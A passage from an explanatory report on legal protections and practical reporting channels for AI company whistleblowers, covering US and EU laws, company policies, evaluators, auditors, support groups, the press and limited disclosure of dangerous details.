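This engineer is the best protected person in these three examples. Securities law forbids material lies in private share sales as well as public ones, and a failed test could matter to investors because it might delay the launch. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The engineer is probably not a "covered employee", but any employee can report a suspected violation of either law under section 1102.5. The trade secret immunity would let the engineer give the document in confidence to a lawyer or the SEC.

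If the engineer tells a manager and the company dismisses the engineer the next day, California law applies but Dodd-Frank does not. Both apply if the engineer files a written report with the SEC first. If the SEC later collects $20 million because of the report, the engineer's award would be between $2 million and $6 million. But the SEC does not have to act, and it has not announced any case based on complaints from Haugen or the OpenAI insiders.

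### A dangerous model that breaks no law

Suppose a safety tester in California finds that a model will guide an attacker through disabling the controls of small water companies. The tester thinks an attack could kill a dozen people and cause $40 million in damage. The AI company adds a weak safeguard and releases the model. Its published framework does not cover this danger, and it has made no false statements.

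The tester seems to have no violation to report under section 1102.5. SB 53 covers employees like the tester, but it doesn't help either, because the likely harm is below its threshold and a human would be directing the attack. Judges have also developed a rule against dismissals that violate public policy. The tester might invoke it, but LawAI warns that even lawyers find it hard to predict when courts will accept such claims.

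If the tester worked in New York, section 740 would probably apply, provided they had first tried to tell their employer. In Europe, the tester could report to the AI Office that the company had failed to reduce a systemic risk, though the office might decide that attacks on small water companies were not systemic. Under Grassley's bill, the tester could tell a regulator or a member of Congress and argue that the weak safeguard was not an appropriate response.

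California's SB 53 would protect the tester if the danger were larger, for example if the model could help a novice make a virus capable of killing thousands. It would not clearly protect a colleague in marketing who read the same results and reported them. The law would work better if protection depended on what employees had learnt rather than on their job descriptions.

### Knowledge that touches classified work

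In the last example, an AI company's model finds a weakness in encryption that hospitals use, and the company tells the NSA. A cryptographer at the company begins to suspect that the agency wants to keep the weakness secret so it can use it for spying, and that the hospitals will never hear about it.

Something similar could plausibly happen. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings. They also said the weaknesses they had reported to the government posed no immediate threat to the public. Such secrecy is reasonable because publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it helps criminals.

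At first, the hypothetical cryptographer is in much the same legal position as Haugen. The discovery belongs to a private company, so trade secret law and a confidentiality contract protect it. The cryptographer could be fired and sued for giving it to a newspaper, and possibly prosecuted under trade secret law, but could show it to a lawyer while looking for a lawful way to report it.

An NSA request for silence does not by itself make a company's independent discovery classified. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. But the agency's reply might be classified, for example if it names the foreign targets that use the same encryption. The Espionage Act also covers "information relating to the national defense", a phrase that does not mention classification, so a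 prosecutor could try to apply it to unmarked company files. That would be a difficult case if the government had never controlled the information.

The cryptographer's position changes much more if the company signs a contract to continue the research for the NSA. The agency can classify the results, and the cryptographer would have to get a security clearance and sign a government secrecy agreement. Passing the results to a journalist could then lead to prison, as it could have for Edward Snowden, and a jury would not weigh the benefit to hospitals. Even a lawyer would need clearance and permission to see the classified details. The cryptographer's lawyers could not redact classified files and give them to reporters the way Haugen's lawyers could with her documents.

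The new AI laws would offer little help. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts, which would exclude an unauthorised release of classified information.

The cryptographer could still go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. The 2018 law that protects intelligence contractors forbids retaliation for such reports but gives them no right to sue. Some may not know they can report. In August 2026, a government watchdog found that the NSA's non-disclosure agreements did not comply with whistleblower law and that the agency routinely failed to teach staff their rights, according to Wagner (2026) in *Watchdog*.

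More AI staff may soon face this problem. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was already working with AI companies on secret safety measures in August. Such cooperation may make dangerous models safer, but it could also put evidence about them behind classification rules, leaving the people who understand a danger with fewer places to report it lawfully.

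## Whom could an AI insider approach in practice?

For most AI insiders, the best first contact is an independent lawyer, who can keep a secret and work out whom else they can approach with legal protection. Managers can act fastest, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish rules for reporting to them, but no leading AI company publishes regular figures on how well its reporting system works. Outside evaluators may understand a dangerous model better than a regulator would, but an employee who confides in them usually has no legal protection. Newspapers reach the most people, but going to them exposes a source more than any other option.

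### Reporting inside the company

In October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The current version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), separates misconduct from concerns about AI safety. Someone who reports misconduct should hear back within two business days and get an update within 30 days. During this time, an investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved.

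A safety concern gets a lighter review. OpenAI's compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can then pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the company has already made a proper business decision. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. The process is a sensible way to settle ordinary disagreements between engineers, but it wouldn't have helped Sophie Zhang much, because the right people at Facebook knew about the Honduran network and still took months to remove it.

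OpenAI staff can report anonymously through a service called the Integrity Line, and the compliance team can reply without learning who they are. Staff may also go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company. OpenAI's policy does not name outside evaluators as recipients of reports, and it lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk. Reports go to the executive in charge of that framework (Jared Kaplan at the time), and reports about that executive go to the president. The person who receives a complaint may therefore have approved the decision being reported. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also describes an emergency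 system for harmful uses of its models and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

The widest comparison of AI companies' whistleblowing policies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It rated nine companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether investigators are independent.

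| Company | What outsiders could read in mid-2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its policy on breaches of the scaling framework | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Its full policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | A harassment policy and a code of conduct | 4.7 |
| xAI | A brief statement about protection for reports to government | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics | 0.5 |
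| Mistral | A statement that a policy exists | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | Nothing | 0 |

The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, which the Integrity Line provides, and correcting this would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6. The scores for Google and Meta also depend on the companies' own survey answers. Google, for example, said it broadly protects staff who go to outsiders, including accredited journalists, after internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the same answer but added a note that mentioned only government agencies, and the note is much closer to its written policy. An employee would be wise to trust the written policy over the survey.

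All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work and for independent certification of those systems. A company can therefore get full marks for a hotline even if no employee trusts it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employer's policy. Meta is writing new rules for reports about AI risks. But the institute judged that Meta had undermined a reasonable policy by enforcing the non-disparagement agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams signed.

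A policy may also be hard to enforce. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and a company's promise not to retaliate may add nothing to the protection that statutes already give. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI, though it calls the company's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. OpenAI had at least partly followed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but its policy offers no appeal and does not promise the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires.

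The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers. AIWI reports that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. That figure does not show how much an internal report adds to the risk, because most whistleblowers start internally, including three-quarters of those with successful SEC cases. The warning about lawyers is sounder, because a company's lawyers have to act in the company's interest, however sympathetic they are to the insider.

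### The campaign for published policies

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, and more than 35 organisations and individuals signed up. It asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies first, and then figures on how staff use them, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the rate of retaliation. Publication lets people compare employers before they take a job, and it should not reveal trade secrets. Transformer reported that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Karl Koch, who leads AIWI, declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

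The campaign did not prompt OpenAI's original policy, which came out nine months before the campaign started. OpenAI also said it was already revising that policy when AIWI sent its comments. The campaign more plausibly influenced Anthropic, which published its policy five months after the launch, when no scandal was forcing it to. But SB 53 was about to require an anonymous channel for safety staff, so Anthropic would have needed written procedures anyway. The campaign may have persuaded it to make them public.

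### Evaluators and the new auditors

An outside evaluator can test a model, compare the result with what the company published and recognise a problem that a regulator might miss. Koch et al. note that outside investigators found an incident involving OpenAI's agents that the company had kept quiet about for weeks. To follow up an insider's concern, an evaluator needs to know which version of the model it involves, what test the company ran and which records could confirm or refute it.

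Most evaluators are private organisations, and the main American whistleblower laws protect reports to managers, government bodies and sometimes legislators. An employee who tells an evaluator more than the company has authorised therefore has about as much protection under these laws as one who tells a stranger. OpenAI's dismissal of a researcher who dealt with METR shows how sharply an employer and an employee can disagree about what the company authorised.

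An evaluator may also be unable to act on what an insider tells it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release test results fall under a non-disclosure agreement or need OpenAI's approval, and that some findings stay internal. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because evaluators see unreleased products. METR said that OpenAI's review of one of its reports had not changed the report's conclusions. Still, an insider who hopes that an evaluator will warn the public should first find out whether the evaluator's contract allows it.

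Evaluators differ in independence too. OpenAI said it had no financial ties to METR or the American and British government testers, apart from giving them free use of its models for evaluations. Google pays evaluators but says the payment does not depend on their conclusions. Meta listed Scale AI when asked about testers with no financial ties to the company, although Meta bought a 49 percent stake in Scale AI in 2025.

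A company could make its evaluators a protected channel by naming them in its whistleblowing policy and promising not to punish staff who bring them a concern in good faith. Its contract with the evaluators would let them investigate and say publicly if the company obstructed them. Anthropic seems closest to this. The institute gave it full marks for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies and gave OpenAI zero. AIWI thinks evaluators may also be able to use Anthropic's own reporting channel, though it was still checking how far the policy extends. Congress or a state could go further and bind every company by extending legal protection to reports made to approved evaluators.

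An insider who approaches government testers has a stronger claim to legal protection. California law protects reports to federal agencies about suspected violations of the law, probably including those to the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. The centre's independence is less certain. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An insider worried about a model that the White House wants released might prefer to approach the state attorney general.

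The White House Accord will soon add another kind of outsider, the external auditor. Six companies signed this voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

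None of the published deadlines concerns protection for employees who talk to the auditors. The auditors also will not have the duties of the accountants who check public companies' finances. If those accountants find a serious illegal act and the company fails to deal with it, American law can require them to make sure the SEC is told. An AI auditor who found a dangerous model might have to report its findings only to the company that hired it.

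Two people in the auditing business have also called for tighter rules. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai and the commentator would both benefit from rules that kept out cheaper competitors, but they are right that a company choosing its own auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one. An insider should not assume that an auditor is independent just because the accord describes it that way.

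### Lawyers and support groups

A lawyer can act on an insider's behalf without taking over the decision. Conversations with a lawyer are generally legally confidential, but those with a support group's campaign staff may not be. Anyone who contacts one of these groups should therefore ask early whether they are speaking to a lawyer who represents them.

AIWI, founded in 2024 and hosted by the German nonprofit Whistleblower-Netzwerk, is the most specialised of the groups. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent technical experts they help choose, without revealing confidential information. This suits someone who has noticed a strange test result and doesn't know whether it matters, but a question stripped of confidential details may be too general to answer. AIWI also connects insiders with free lawyers and points them to organisations that give grants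 for legal costs. Its published case studies don't show what it has achieved for its own clients.

Psst, an American nonprofit for technology workers, offers free legal advice and a secure place to deposit information, called Safe. Psst's *Meta is finally held accountable* (2026) says the group helps people decide when and how to disclose, and argues that layoffs make workers less willing to come forward. Psst also looks for people with similar concerns. Suppose one engineer knows that a company shortened a safety test, and another, on a different team, knows that the published report describes the full test. Neither can prove much alone, but a lawyer who hears from both can see that the report is false.

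Matching could ease the fear of being the only person to speak, and two independent accounts are harder to dismiss as a personal grudge. But it works only if enough people deposit information, and the relevant teams at AI companies are small. It is also a poor choice for an urgent danger, because a second person may never come forward.

Whistleblower Aid has the strongest public record. It represented Haugen, Meta's virtual-reality researchers and Peiter Zatko, a former head of security at Twitter who accused the company in 2022 of misleading regulators about its defences. All of them obtained hearings in Congress. The results from regulators are weaker, since the SEC has announced no action over Haugen's complaints. A foundation belonging to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar gave Whistleblower Aid $150,000 in the year before Haugen went public. Opponents will look for such donations, even though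 they don't make a client's documents less genuine, so a source should ask who funds a group before opponents do.

The Signals Network, a nonprofit that works in the United States and Europe, offers help that lawyers usually do not, including psychological support and temporary housing. It has supported Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Kenya for an outsourcing company, Sama. Motaung lost his job in 2019 after trying to organise his colleagues, and later sued Sama and Meta. Kenyan courts have allowed the case against Meta to proceed even though Meta was not his direct employer.

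His case is relevant to AI because Sama's workers in Kenya also labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI. People in such jobs may see dangerous material before anyone at headquarters, but they are far from the people who can act on it. OpenAI asks its extended workforce to report to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI staff. An outsourcing company that depends on OpenAI's business may not want to pass on bad news. The SEC pays awards to foreign whistleblowers, but American courts have generally not extended the Dodd-Frank Act's protection from retaliation to people who work abroad. A local lawyer is therefore more important for these workers than for an engineer in San Francisco.

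### What the press would need

Journalists are most useful when a company has misled the public or ignored its own staff and no regulator has acted. They need evidence they can check. A safety test for an AI model is harder to understand than a court order to a phone company, and a reporter who misreads the test could publish an alarming story that the company quickly refutes.

Suppose a reporter receives a leaked test result in which a model gave useful instructions for making a nerve agent in 40 percent of trials. The reporter can't interpret that number without knowing which version of the model the company tested. Developers often give testers a "helpful-only" version, one not trained to refuse dangerous requests, so that the test measures the model's capabilities. The public version might refuse every time. The reporter also needs to know how many trials there were, who judged the answers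 and whether the instructions were more useful than a textbook.

A press partnership with an AI insider should include a reporter who can read technical results and at least two outside experts who don't work for the company or a competitor. The experts could examine the evidence under a promise of confidentiality and write down what it does and does not support. The company should have time to answer specific findings. This would take longer than an ordinary exclusive, but it would reduce the risk of a correction, which would hurt both the source and the newspaper.

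Having one legal team redact all the documents, as in Haugen's case, suits AI disclosures best, because a single missed line could do harm. A source should also see a lawyer before promising a journalist anything or handing over a file. A newspaper's lawyers represent the newspaper, and by the time they become involved, the source may already have broken a contract.

### Keeping dangerous details out

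Companies and governments have good reasons to fear AI disclosures. A leaked document could help people misuse a model or show them how to steal it. According to Transformer, executives also fear letting staff freely release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. These concerns justify limits on what an insider reveals and to whom, but not silence, because an outsider can usually judge whether a company behaved properly without learning how to recreate the danger.

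| Concern | What the recipient needs | What the insider can usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A company released a model that had failed a weapons test | The name and date of the test, the company's own limit, the result and who approved the release | The questions, the model's answers and any laboratory steps |
| Poor security could let someone steal a model | Which promised protection is missing, and since when | Where the weakness is and how to exploit it |
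| A company concealed an incident | What happened, whom it affected and who decided not to report it | The code used in the attack and victims' personal data |

Outsiders can't check a limited disclosure. The company can say that the missing details would change the conclusion, and sometimes it will be right. Where the law allows it, an insider can reduce this problem by giving a fuller account to a regulator with the power to demand records. If the press becomes involved later, it needs only the facts about how the company behaved.

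Even reporting the bare fact that a released model explains how to make a poison may be dangerous, because some readers will ask it for instructions. Computer security researchers have a well-tested way to handle this problem. They tell the maker privately, allow a fixed period for repairs, often 90 days, and then publish. This would work for a model that a company runs on its own servers, since the company can add a safeguard or withdraw the model. It would not work for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and nobody can recall the copies. It is then better to tell a government agency that can prepare for misuse, and the public account may have to leave out what the model can do.

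Companies should not have the final say on which details are dangerous. They could easily apply that label to facts that are merely embarrassing, such as the name of an executive who overruled the safety team. An outside expert or regulator is better placed to decide, and could explain why each detail was omitted without revealing the detail itself.

### Keeping the job, or having left it

An employee who wants to stay should normally see an independent lawyer before making a serious complaint. The lawyer can read the employment contract and the terms of any shares, and work out whom the employee can report to with legal protection. The order of reporting matters because New York law usually calls for a report to the employer first, while Dodd-Frank protects only people who have already reported to the SEC.

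The next step is usually a written report through the company's official channel. It should identify the rule or danger, give the supporting facts and request a specific response, such as delaying a launch. The report can also help show later that the company knew about the problem. AIWI suggests first asking whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the problem and how the company has treated earlier critics. If the managers already know and approve, they will mainly learn from an internal report who objects.

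If the company does nothing, the employee can go to a regulator whose rules cover the problem, or to a legislator if no rule does. The employee can reasonably skip the internal step when the danger is immediate or when the report is about the people who would receive it, provided the relevant law allows this. The press is the last option for someone who wants to keep the job, because OpenAI, for example, treats an unauthorised leak as misconduct, and American law rarely overrides that.

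Someone who has left the company cannot be dismissed, but still has confidentiality duties and may own shares that are hard to sell without the company's cooperation. A lawyer should first read the exit agreement. A former employee who still has company files should show them to the lawyer before anyone else, because keeping them may have broken a contract. It is often safer to give a regulator a signed account of what happened, and say which records would confirm it, than to hand over the files.

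Internal channels are less useful to former employees than to current ones. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI did not include former employees among those its policy protects, though its European terms do cover them. Google said its policy protects former employees. A former employee can therefore often consult a lawyer and then go straight to a regulator, but a short warning to the company is still worthwhile if it could prevent harm that week.

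Former employees have less to lose by speaking to the press, as several of OpenAI's critics have done, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a company can truthfully reply that it has retired the system in question. A former employee who plans to speak should therefore contact a lawyer soon after leaving, while a regulator can still examine the model and the people who tested it still work at the company.
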